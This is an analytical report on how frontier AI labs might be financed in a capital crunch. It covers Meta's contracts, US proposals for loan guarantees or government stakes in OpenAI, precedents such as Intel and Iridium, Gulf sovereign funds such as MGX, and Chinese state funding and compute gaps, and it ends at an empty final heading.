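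In March 2026, Meta had $237.7 billion of contracts it couldn't cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, network equipment, data centers and consumer hardware. It added about $24 billion in April. Another $182.9 billion of leases had not yet begun. These commitments cover many years, and only $47.7 billion of the contracts fell due in 2027. That is about a fifth of what S&P now expects Meta to spend on long-lived assets that year. The comparison is rough, because cloud rent isn't capital expenditure and Meta has probably signed more contracts since. Still, in the spring of 2026 Meta seems to have been free to cancel most of its planned spending for 2027.

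Rent on finished buildings can make a slowdown worse, because the company still owes it and has to cut spending on new chips and experiments instead. Meta can afford Hyperion's $3.1 billion a year, but a similar commitment would be much more dangerous for a company without a large advertising business. Lenders to that company's landlord could be safe only if someone richer had guaranteed the rent.

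## Proposals for the US government to fund or rescue AI companies

The US government had not rescued any frontier lab by early December 2026. The proposal it discussed most was OpenAI's reported offer to give the government a stake, which would have brought the company no cash. Federal money could keep one lab's research going through a capital crunch, but it couldn't replace what the hyperscalers spend on data centers.

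### From a backstop to a 5% stake

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for the company's data centers. Guarantees would have let OpenAI's partners borrow more, and at lower rates. Friar withdrew the suggestion after an outcry, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. He said the company had, however, discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

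The White House quickly rejected the idea. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, promised no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would replace one that failed, as Gill reports in *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*. Unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Sacks's argument holds if one lab fails but is much weaker if a capital crunch hits several at once.

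In 2026 the discussion moved from loans to shares. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in AI and could pay the returns to American households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) collects press reports that, by June, White House officials had been discussing a stake with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate the shares. Trump confirmed that officials were considering the idea, and later that month he said it would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *It would make 'em rich*). He also said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just proposed that the government take 50% of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, "aren't that far apart" on economics.

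In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a late September interview, Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

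| Stage | What happened | Cash for a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Friar suggested loan guarantees, then withdrew the idea | None |
| Offer | OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake | None |
| Talks | Trump said the US might take stakes | None |
| Policy | Tax credits for data center infrastructure | Indirect, through cheaper compute |
| Funding | Loans and grants to power, chip and quantum companies | None directly |

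The government has committed the funding in the last row, but to companies in related industries rather than to AI labs. It backed a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centers, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to grant $2.013 billion to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares, according to Deutscher.

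The labs do earn money by selling to the government. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, which is less than the cash OpenAI expects to burn every two days in 2026.

Some critics use "bailout" more broadly. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) object to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which they say is full of gifts to the AI industry. Faster permits would help a half-built data center waiting for a power line but would do very little for a lab that can't pay its bills, so "subsidy" seems a better word.

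### Why a donated stake brings in no money

At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in October, 5% of the company would be worth $62.5 billion. If the government bought new shares at that price, OpenAI would have enough cash for well over a year. If OpenAI gave the shares away, it would raise no cash. In both cases, an investor's 10% stake would shrink to 9.5%, but only the purchase would offset that dilution by adding $62.5 billion to the company's cash.

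Households wouldn't see much money soon either. OpenAI is years away from having spare cash to pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell its shares. If it sold all of them for $62.5 billion, each American household would receive a one-time payment of about $470.

OpenAI might still gain from the gift. Reuters suggested that it could improve relations with an administration that was regulating AI more actively. Lenders might also charge OpenAI less interest if they assumed the government would protect a company it partly owned, though a 5% stake would not oblige the government to help.

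The fund could also provide cash to AI companies if it used public money to buy new shares in them. OpenAI's paper proposed that the fund back developers of frontier models. But the money would most likely have to come from Congress. Without that money, OpenAI would be giving away a stake about three times as large as the one it struggled to sell to investors in the autumn.

### Which kinds of help need Congress

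The government can only spend money that Congress has appropriated, so a president who wants to act quickly needs an existing law that covers the payment.

| Form of help | What the company gets | New vote in Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Cash it must repay | Usually |
| Loan guarantee | Cheaper private loans | Usually |
| Share purchase | Cash it doesn't have to repay | Yes, unless an existing fund allows it |
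| Tax credit | A lower tax bill, sometimes paid in cash | Yes, unless an existing credit applies |
| Defense contract | Payment for a service | No, if the existing budget covers it |

A government loan helps most when private lenders refuse to lend at any interest rate. The Federal Reserve can make emergency loans without a new vote by Congress, but it needs the Treasury secretary's approval. Since 2010, it has had to make these loans through programs open to a broad group of borrowers, and it can't design a program to save a single company from bankruptcy. It therefore couldn't lend to OpenAI alone, though it might be able to set up a program for all data center owners.

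The Pentagon also has a lending office, which Congress gave $500 million in 2025 to support up to $100 billion of loans, mainly for critical minerals and related industries. A president would have to interpret that purpose very broadly to cover an AI lab.

With a guarantee, private lenders provide the cash and the government pays if the borrower doesn't. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a data center. Lenders might ask for 15%, as buyers of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds did in October, but perhaps only 6% with a federal guarantee. The developer would then save $900 million a year in interest, and the government would take on the risk:

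*expected cost = amount guaranteed × chance of default × share of the debt lost*

If a guaranteed $10 billion loan has a 20% chance of default, and a default would lose 60% of the principal, the guarantee's expected cost is $1.2 billion. Federal budget rules charge a program for roughly its expected cost, so Congress could back $100 billion of such loans by setting aside $12 billion. That small set-aside makes guarantees politically attractive but also dangerous, because AI borrowers depend on the same few customers and could easily default together. If they all did, the government would owe $60 billion.

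Congress could also extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centers. The owner of a $10 billion site would receive $3.5 billion. The People United, a campaign group, claims in *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits as well as loans. An ordinary credit is worth little to a company that loses money and owes little tax, but the law lets chip makers collect theirs in cash. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so it would benefit only if the data centers' owners passed on some of the credit through lower rent.

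A defense contract is the fastest option because the Pentagon already has a budget for buying technology. But the Pentagon has to receive something useful in return, which limits how much it can pay before the contract becomes a disguised subsidy.

### Iridium's satellites

The Pentagon has kept a failed technology company's network running before. Iridium, a satellite phone company led by Motorola, spent about $5 billion on 66 satellites. It began service in late 1998 with expensive, bulky phones, attracted few customers and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Motorola planned to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere.

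In December 2000, a group of investors bought the whole system for $25 million. The Pentagon gave the new company a two-year, $72 million contract for unlimited use by 20,000 government users, and the government took on much of the liability for falling satellites. The network survived, and the company eventually won enough customers to pay for a second generation of satellites.

Iridium's owners lost nearly everything despite the Pentagon's rescue. The buyers paid half a cent for each dollar that had been invested in the network, so the new company only had to cover running costs, which made the rescue cheap.

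A bankrupt data center could follow the same path, with a new owner buying it at a steep discount and the Pentagon as its first customer. A lab would be harder to rescue this way because its models soon become obsolete without further research. The Pentagon paid Iridium $36 million a year, and OpenAI expects to burn that much, adjusted for inflation, in about half a day. A similar contract could keep an old model available to soldiers, but it would not pay for frontier development.

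### The government's Intel shares

In August 2025, the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel for 433 million new shares, at $20.47 each. Including earlier grants, the government converted about $11 billion of support into a stake of almost 10%, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*.

Unlike a lab that donates its shares, Intel received $8.9 billion in cash, but nearly all of it came from grants and a defense program that the government had already awarded to the company. Shareholders gave up a tenth of Intel mostly for money they had expected it to get anyway, though the deal made the payment more certain.

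No frontier lab has billions of dollars in unpaid federal grants that the government could convert into shares. The quantum deals show that the Commerce Department will trade other grants for shares, but they total $2 billion across nine companies, which is small by AI standards. Even the $8.9 billion that Intel received would cover little more than two months of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026.

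Intel also had factories that the government wanted to keep in American hands, and those factories will be useful for longer than any AI model. OpenAI's most valuable assets are its staff, who could leave, and software that quickly becomes outdated. If a lab failed after a rescue, the government would have much less to sell than if Intel failed.

Trump regards the Intel deal as a success. He told *TIME* that it had made the country about $60 billion, according to Stan. Each share would have to be worth about $159 for that to be right, and the profit exists only on paper until the government sells. Still, because he believes the deal made so much money, he will probably want the government to take other stakes.

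### What the federal budget could cover

Congress authorized about $901 billion for national defense for fiscal year 2026. The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development, about half of it military, so the two budgets overlap.

| Yearly cost | Amount | Compared with federal research | Compared with national defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for future models, at the rate of early 2026 | $19 billion | 10% | 2% |
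| OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | 23% | 5% |
| OpenAI's expected spending in 2027 | $145 billion | 73% | 16% |
| Four hyperscalers' capital expenditure planned for 2026 | $720–740 billion | 360–370% | 80–82% |

The cash burn is the most useful figure for estimating the size of a rescue, because customers already pay for the rest of the lab's spending. The government could find $45 billion in an emergency, but that would be a remarkable sum to give one company. It is about five times the yearly budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research. The lab would need more money the next year, so a single payment would quickly turn into a program that Congress had to renew.

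The US government could not realistically pay for the whole data center buildout in peacetime, because it would cost as much as four-fifths of the defense budget. But in a capital crunch, the government would only need to cover the roughly $80 billion to $100 billion of the 2026 plans that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta couldn't pay for from their own cash. That is still close to half of all federal research spending, and it would go to some of the richest companies in the world.

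The government could therefore afford the research compute of one lab, or perhaps two. It could also keep existing models running for the military and guarantee loans for a limited number of data centers. It would have to choose which labs and data centers to save, so frontier AI development would probably become slower and more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI each expect their annual costs to grow a great deal. If they are right, the share of costs that the government could afford will shrink.

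### The case for a rescue

Treasury analysts warned that an AI crash could hurt people who never invested in AI, according to NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*. In a report for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, they expected a downturn to spread through stock markets, private lenders, data center builders, chip makers and utilities. But they expected a smaller immediate crash than the one after the dot-com boom, followed by slower growth.

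The government let most dot-com companies fail, so this forecast is a weak argument for saving a lab. If banks or insurers got into trouble, the government could support them directly. That might stop a wider panic even if the lab that caused the trouble went bankrupt.

The military argument is more convincing, but it justifies less spending. Armed forces that rely on a model need it to keep working, and they wouldn't want a foreign buyer to get the technology behind it. Serving existing models costs much less than building better ones, as Anthropic's accounts show.

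Competition with China is the argument most likely to persuade a president to pay for new models. Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The People United also quotes his AI adviser as insisting that the country "can't afford to go backwards", which is hard to reconcile with letting labs fail. If a crunch stopped American labs while Chinese ones kept improving, the government would face great pressure to act. However, Google and Microsoft could keep funding frontier work with their own cash for some time. Rescuing OpenAI would protect an American lead only if OpenAI could do something important that those two companies couldn't.

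### The opponents of a bailout

The best economic argument against a rescue is that if lenders expect the government to save AI companies, they will lend too much and charge too little, which makes a crash more likely and larger. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, makes this point in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026). He worries about opaque debts, special-purpose vehicles and a shrinking group of lenders, and suspects that investors are counting on a rescue like the one banks received in 2008.

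Bond prices suggest that most lenders are not counting on a government rescue. Buyers wouldn't have demanded more than 15% from CoreWeave in October if they had expected the government to repay them. Schiff's concern fits the largest companies better, because investors might think the government would never let them fail. But those companies also have enough income to justify low interest rates, so it is hard to tell whether their rates reflect that income or an expected rescue.

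Adam Schiff planned a Senate resolution against bailing out companies and wealthy investors who had made speculative bets on AI (Political Wire, *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution*, 2026). House progressives had already called on Congress in October to reject AI bailouts (Common Dreams, *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, 2026). Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters led the House resolution, which argues that failing AI companies should go through ordinary bankruptcy (Uniting Now, *HOUSE DEMOCRATS PROPOSE LETTING AI COMPANIES GO BANKRUPT*, 2026).

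Ordinary bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily halt a lab. A court can let a company keep operating while it reduces its debts, and a buyer may then take over. The Pentagon's contract with Iridium's new owners fits this position, because Iridium's old shareholders and lenders had already taken their losses.

The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes corporate influence on government, wants Democrats to refuse public funds for an AI industry rescue under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Sherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now for the demands that would follow a crash.

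Preparing early makes sense because rescues written in a hurry tend to be bad. An absolute refusal to bail out AI companies is harder to believe. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) describe AI as an overleveraged industry whose troubles could devastate the economy. They still want Democrats to refuse, because after 2008 voters punished the party for seeming to save bankers and abandon everyone else. But voters would also blame a government that let a recession get worse, so opponents of a bailout need a plan to protect workers and banks without protecting AI investors.

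Opposition to bailouts also comes from the right. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that Republicans should oppose them too.

### What Scott Bessent has ruled out

Bessent's best-known statements don't go as far as refusing the labs a bailout, though he has a reputation for having done so. In August 2025, he said that a government stake in Nvidia, a very profitable company, was "not on the table right now" because Nvidia didn't need financial support.

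In September 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the administration would not give AI labs a "liability shield". Some lab employees had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Bessent complained that the labs wanted the government to relieve them of liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was talking about legal responsibility for harm, and a company can bear that responsibility in full and still receive a government loan.

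*The credit cracks are spreading from empty offices to the AI boom* (Mark, 2026) reprints a social media post claiming that Bessent had refused to let taxpayers cover the labs' "reckless private credit borrowing". The post appeared on the same day as the CNBC interview and is probably a misreading of it.

In October, Bessent told investors at a private conference, "I don't see a systemic problem", according to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering*. He cited the profits of leading AI companies and the money their founders had at stake. Bessent had a reason to sound calm, because technology shares were falling that week (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). He didn't say what he would do if his forecast turned out wrong.

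Bessent has ruled out a legal shield for the labs and, in 2025, ruled out a government stake in Nvidia. None of these statements rules out a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares in a lab. The clearest refusals of a bailout came from Sacks and the unnamed officials in November 2025, before the credit squeeze, and those refusals don't bind the administration now.

### After the November elections

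Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale. This makes a new rescue fund or a large tax credit for data centers less likely. Waters, a leading opponent of a bailout, is the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees banks. She would normally become its chair and could soon be in charge of hearings on a bailout.

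The elections had less effect on what Trump can do without Congress. He still controls defense contracts, existing loan programs and grants that agencies haven't yet paid. A resolution like Schiff's would state a position without changing the law. A binding ban would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

The politics of a rescue can change quickly, as they did in 2008. The House rejected the $700 billion bank rescue on September 29, shares plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Democrats controlled both chambers then as well. In December, the Senate blocked a separate rescue for carmakers, and President George W. Bush lent them money from the bank rescue fund eight days later.

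Bush could do that because Congress had already created an enormous fund with loosely written rules. Trump has nothing comparable for AI. If OpenAI ran out of money in an otherwise healthy economy, Congress would probably refuse to help. If an AI crash also threatened banks and pensions, Congress might create a general rescue fund, and its rules would matter more than what politicians promised in 2026.

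### Owning a company while regulating it

A government that owned part of a lab would lose money when its own safety rules reduced the lab's profits. Suppose it held 5% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a rule that delayed new models cut that valuation by 10%, the government's stake would lose $6.25 billion in value. Officials might still impose the rule, but they would have one more reason to hesitate, especially if they had promised households a dividend.

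Chip exports already provide a similar case. Trump boasted to *TIME* about the cut the government takes from some Nvidia chip sales. The government restricts such exports partly for national security, but it now earns money when it approves a sale that its security rules might otherwise prevent.

Ownership could also distort competition. If the government owned shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic, Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether regulators were treating it fairly. Taking equal stakes in every leading lab, as OpenAI proposed, would reduce this problem. But it would also give the government an interest in the whole industry's profits, which might hurt smaller rivals.

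A 5% government stake would give the public little control, though some people hope for more. At Intel, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. With the 50% stake that Sanders proposed, the government would have half the votes, so it could block major decisions and push for slower development.

The government can already restrain AI labs without owning shares in them. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5, after an order to keep them from foreign nationals, according to BNN Bloomberg. A bipartisan House bill would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

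Government money might also change which risky work the labs do without reducing how much of it they do. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had found weaknesses that criminals or foreign governments might exploit. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

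The request was partly a safety measure, because fewer people would know how to carry out new attacks. But the NSA both protects and breaks codes, so it may want the research to continue in secret. A lab that depended on defense contracts would find such a request much harder to refuse. The public might then be safer from criminals using the findings, but know less about how the lab and the agency were using them.

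On balance, public money would probably speed up risky work. Politicians are most likely to support a rescue to strengthen the military and compete with China, and those who do will want better models soon. If the government took shares in the companies, it would also have a financial interest in their growth.

A loan with strict conditions would give the government its best chance of getting a lab to show restraint. In 2009, the government forced out the chief executive of General Motors before it agreed to further aid. It could require a lab to accept outside safety testing, or to pause training when a model failed a test. It would have to set these conditions before lending, while the lab had few other sources of money. Once the government had lent tens of billions of dollars, stopping the lab's research would also endanger repayment.

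## Gulf sovereign funds and Chinese state money

Gulf sovereign funds and the Chinese government already support AI. The Gulf funds buy shares in American labs, while the Chinese government pays mainly for chip making and gives AI companies local subsidies. Gulf money could keep one lab running through several months of scarce funding but couldn't replace private investors for long. In China, technology companies pay for most of the compute. Chinese labs have usually stayed less than a year behind the leading labs with far fewer chips, though partly by learning from those labs.

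### MGX's stakes in rival labs

MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has more at stake in frontier AI than any other Gulf investor. Abu Dhabi holds most of the oil in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The firm's founding partners are the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

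MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. It helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round a few months later, and bought more shares when Anthropic listed. After the first day of trading, its paper gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX also invests in the data centers that labs and cloud companies rent. It is the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, an American operator that a group of investors agreed to buy for $40 billion, according to Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*.

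Not all of this is state money. MGX raised $49 billion for its first fund from other sovereign funds, pension funds and large institutions. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a reversal for Abu Dhabi, which had always sent its own oil wealth abroad. Investors in such funds normally sign contracts to pay when the manager asks, so MGX could keep buying for a while after markets fell. But it might have to raise a second fund from pension funds that had just lost money on AI.

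### The Emirati part of OpenAI's round

OpenAI named MGX as one of five investors leading the last part of its earlier $122 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). It was the fifth time MGX had added to its stake, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

MGX's role in the much smaller autumn round is less clear. In early October, MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might invest up to $10 billion, and OpenAI hadn't chosen a lead investor, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites a CNBC report from later that month that UAE investors were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm.

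Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that MGX and SoftBank had taken part in the first $11 billion of OpenAI's round, but it named no leader. The Emirati group was probably the largest investor, since 界面新闻's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* (2026) ("UAE investor group to be largest backer of OpenAI's new round") put its commitment in the billions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions each for SoftBank and Coatue. The round had grown to $15 billion by November 12, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

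The expected terms would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, Dina reported. An option is useful to a lab that is short of cash, because it can wait to see how much compute it can afford. The Emirates, in turn, could get some of their money back as rent. Suppose UAE funds invested $10 billion and OpenAI then rented capacity there for $2 billion a year. After five years, OpenAI would have paid $10 billion in rent, and the funds would still own their shares. The landlord would have to pay for chips and power out of that rent, so not all of it would be profit.

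### What the Emirates want besides profit

The UAE wants AI companies to run their models on its territory. It is planning a 5-gigawatt data center cluster, as large as Meta's Hyperion might eventually become, and has been looking for tenants besides OpenAI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). It needs advanced American chips to fill the site, and can import them only with the US government's approval.

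That gives the UAE a reason to invest in the United States even when the expected profit is modest. David Sacks says that under a 2025 agreement between the two governments, the UAE is to fund American AI infrastructure at least as large and powerful as what it builds at home. IEEE ComSoc also describes a UAE charm offensive that included a public commitment to invest more than $1.4 trillion in the United States. As part of that campaign, the UAE used $2 billion of cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family venture, to make another investment.

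The UAE government is also an OpenAI customer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November, on matters from permits to Mubadala's investments. Lee (2026) notes in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing the funding round at about the same time.

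These aims probably make Emirati investors willing to wait longer for returns than a pension fund would. They also make the investment depend on politics, because if Washington stopped approving chip exports to the UAE, the Emiratis would lose one of their main reasons to support American labs.

Taking the money also gives a foreign state's security chief an interest in a lab, which troubled at least one chief executive. In July 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told staff in a memo that later leaked that accepting Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but he argued for seeking it because staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. Seven months later, MGX helped lead Anthropic's funding round. This is a fairly clear case of a lab's need for capital outweighing its scruples, even when money was plentiful.

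### How long Gulf money would last

MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* ("Abu Dhabi's MGX raises $50 billion to step up AI infrastructure investment"). The table compares this and other Gulf money with the $45 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

| Source of money | Amount | Months of OpenAI's cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| MGX's planned investment in one year | Up to $10 billion | 2.7 |
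| MGX's first fund | $49 billion | 13 |
| All Gulf sovereign funds' investments, first half of 2026 | $53.9 billion | 14 |
| Everything Mubadala owns | $385 billion | 103 |

The figure in the last row is higher than the amount available, because Mubadala would have to sell its whole portfolio to reach it. MGX had also already invested some of its $49 billion in 14 companies by November.

The third row gives a better idea of what the region could do. If Gulf funds kept investing at the same rate, they would invest about $108 billion in a year, and OpenAI's losses would take 42% of that. Their governments could order this in an emergency, but the funds invest in many industries, and OpenAI expects to burn even more from 2028 onward. They could more plausibly cover a gap of three to six months while OpenAI cut costs or prepared to list its shares.

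MGX also has less reason to save OpenAI than an investor that backs only OpenAI. If OpenAI failed, many of its customers would move to Anthropic, and MGX would recover part of its loss through its stake in Anthropic. In a crunch that hurt every lab, MGX might sensibly put its money into the strongest one, which would speed up the failure of the others.

### The Iran war and oil revenue

Gulf sovereign funds have so far kept investing despite the war that began in February 2026. They invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026). Some of those deals were probably well advanced before the war, but in October the funds were still on track for one of their busiest years ever, according to *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026). UAE investors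 also stayed in OpenAI's round while others reduced their commitments.

High oil prices help a Gulf state only if it can ship its oil:

*oil revenue = price × barrels sold*

If the oil price rises by 50% while a Gulf state's oil exports fall by 40%, its oil revenue drops by 10%. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Gulf, but Kuwait and Qatar do not. Abu Dhabi is therefore one of the safer sources of money in the region during a war.

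Saudi Arabia is under more visible strain. In November, a strike hit the Riyadh tower of the kingdom's sovereign fund (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi Arabia’s Vision 2030 faces a costly war test*). The kingdom wants to attract $100 billion of foreign investment a year by 2030 to help transform its economy, but foreign investment has been falling (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s economic transformation collides with war and falling FDI*). Sovereign funds across the region are also taking on larger roles at home (AGSI, *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*). If a government needs its fund to pay for repairs and jobs, the fund will have less money to invest in AI labs in California.

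The war may do its greatest damage later. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) argues that the war is speeding up the world's move from oil to electricity. Oil revenues would then fall sooner, while the war is also straining the reserves meant to fund the Gulf's shift away from oil. Gulf states would have less money to invest but more reason to invest it outside oil.

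Data centers in the region are also exposed to attack. Drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. OpenAI would have to consider that risk before using its option, and lenders would presumably charge more to finance the buildings.

Nobody has yet seen how Gulf funds behave when AI shares crash and oil revenue falls at the same time. The UAE has more exposure to private AI companies than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). A crash would cut the value of its holdings just when the labs were asking it for more money.

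### Who pays for AI in China

The Chinese state puts far more money into chips than into AI models. Its main chip fund, the Big Fund, began a third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. A national AI fund followed in January 2025. Some of its money came from the chip fund, so adding the two totals would count that money twice. In December 2025 the central government launched a venture fund for young companies in AI and several other fields.

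| Source | Announced amount | Whose money it is |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | $47.5 billion, over many years | State |
| National AI fund | $8 billion | State |
| National venture fund | $14 billion to start | State |
| Alibaba, three years from 2025 | $53 billion | Company |
| ByteDance, 2026 | $23 billion | Company |
| Z.ai and MiniMax share sales, January 2026 | $1.2 billion | Mostly private investors |

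The company figures are spending plans. Alibaba announced its plan in February 2025, and the press reported the plan of ByteDance, the founder of TikTok, that December. Both companies may well have spent more since then. Together, the plans come to about $41 billion a year, or about 6% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. The national AI fund would provide just $1.6 billion a year, or 4% of the two Chinese companies' total, even if it spent everything within five years.

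Local governments help in smaller ways. In 2025, Shanghai offered 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers that lower the cost of renting compute. Some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. City investment funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also bought shares in Z.ai. This support could keep a small lab in business, but it wouldn't pay for a large cluster of chips.

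DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, started without backing from a state fund or a technology giant. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with trading profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund (a private fund that trades for wealthy clients) that he also ran. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own work before the United States restricted chip exports in 2022.

State money matters more for chips. Alibaba can afford Nvidia's best chips, but the US government won't let Nvidia sell them to it. Building a domestic replacement takes many years and may never be profitable, which makes it a natural job for the state.

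### Seven months behind with a fifth of the compute

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026, using its capabilities index, that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%.

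Those figures fit the earlier arithmetic surprisingly well. In that illustration, better algorithms and more chips increased a lab's effective compute 12-fold a year. A lab with equally good algorithms but only a fifth of the compute would be behind by:

*lag = log(5) ÷ log(12) ≈ 0.65 years, or about eight months*

The match is partly luck, since national totals are a poor guide to any one lab. But it shows why Chinese labs can do well with so much less compute. If their compute grows as fast as their rivals', they stay the same distance behind. In a capital crunch, compute grows more slowly, and the distance keeps increasing. In the same illustration, a lab whose compute stopped growing would fall almost seven months further behind every year. China's record is therefore somewhat reassuring about a lab with a small budget, but much less so about a lab whose budget has stopped growing.

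Export controls make the comparison even harder. Liang said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. An American lab that lost half its funding could still rent the best chips, perhaps at lower prices, so it should do better than a Chinese lab with the same budget. However, some Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones, so they may have more compute than official figures show. That would make them look more efficient than they are.

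Chinese labs also learn from the leaders, in part through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the models improved. Still, copying answers is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them, and followers also benefit from knowing what is possible.

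This would help explain why, in Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax and Z.ai spent proportionally less on exploration than OpenAI did, since other labs had already done the exploring. If a crunch made every leading lab cut its experiments, there would be no lab ahead to copy, and the seven-month gap would be a poor measure of how much progress the world had lost.

American labs can also learn from Chinese ones, because DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods and release models that anyone can download. American labs short of money could adopt their efficiency improvements, which would soften a crunch a little.

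### Would an American crash help China?

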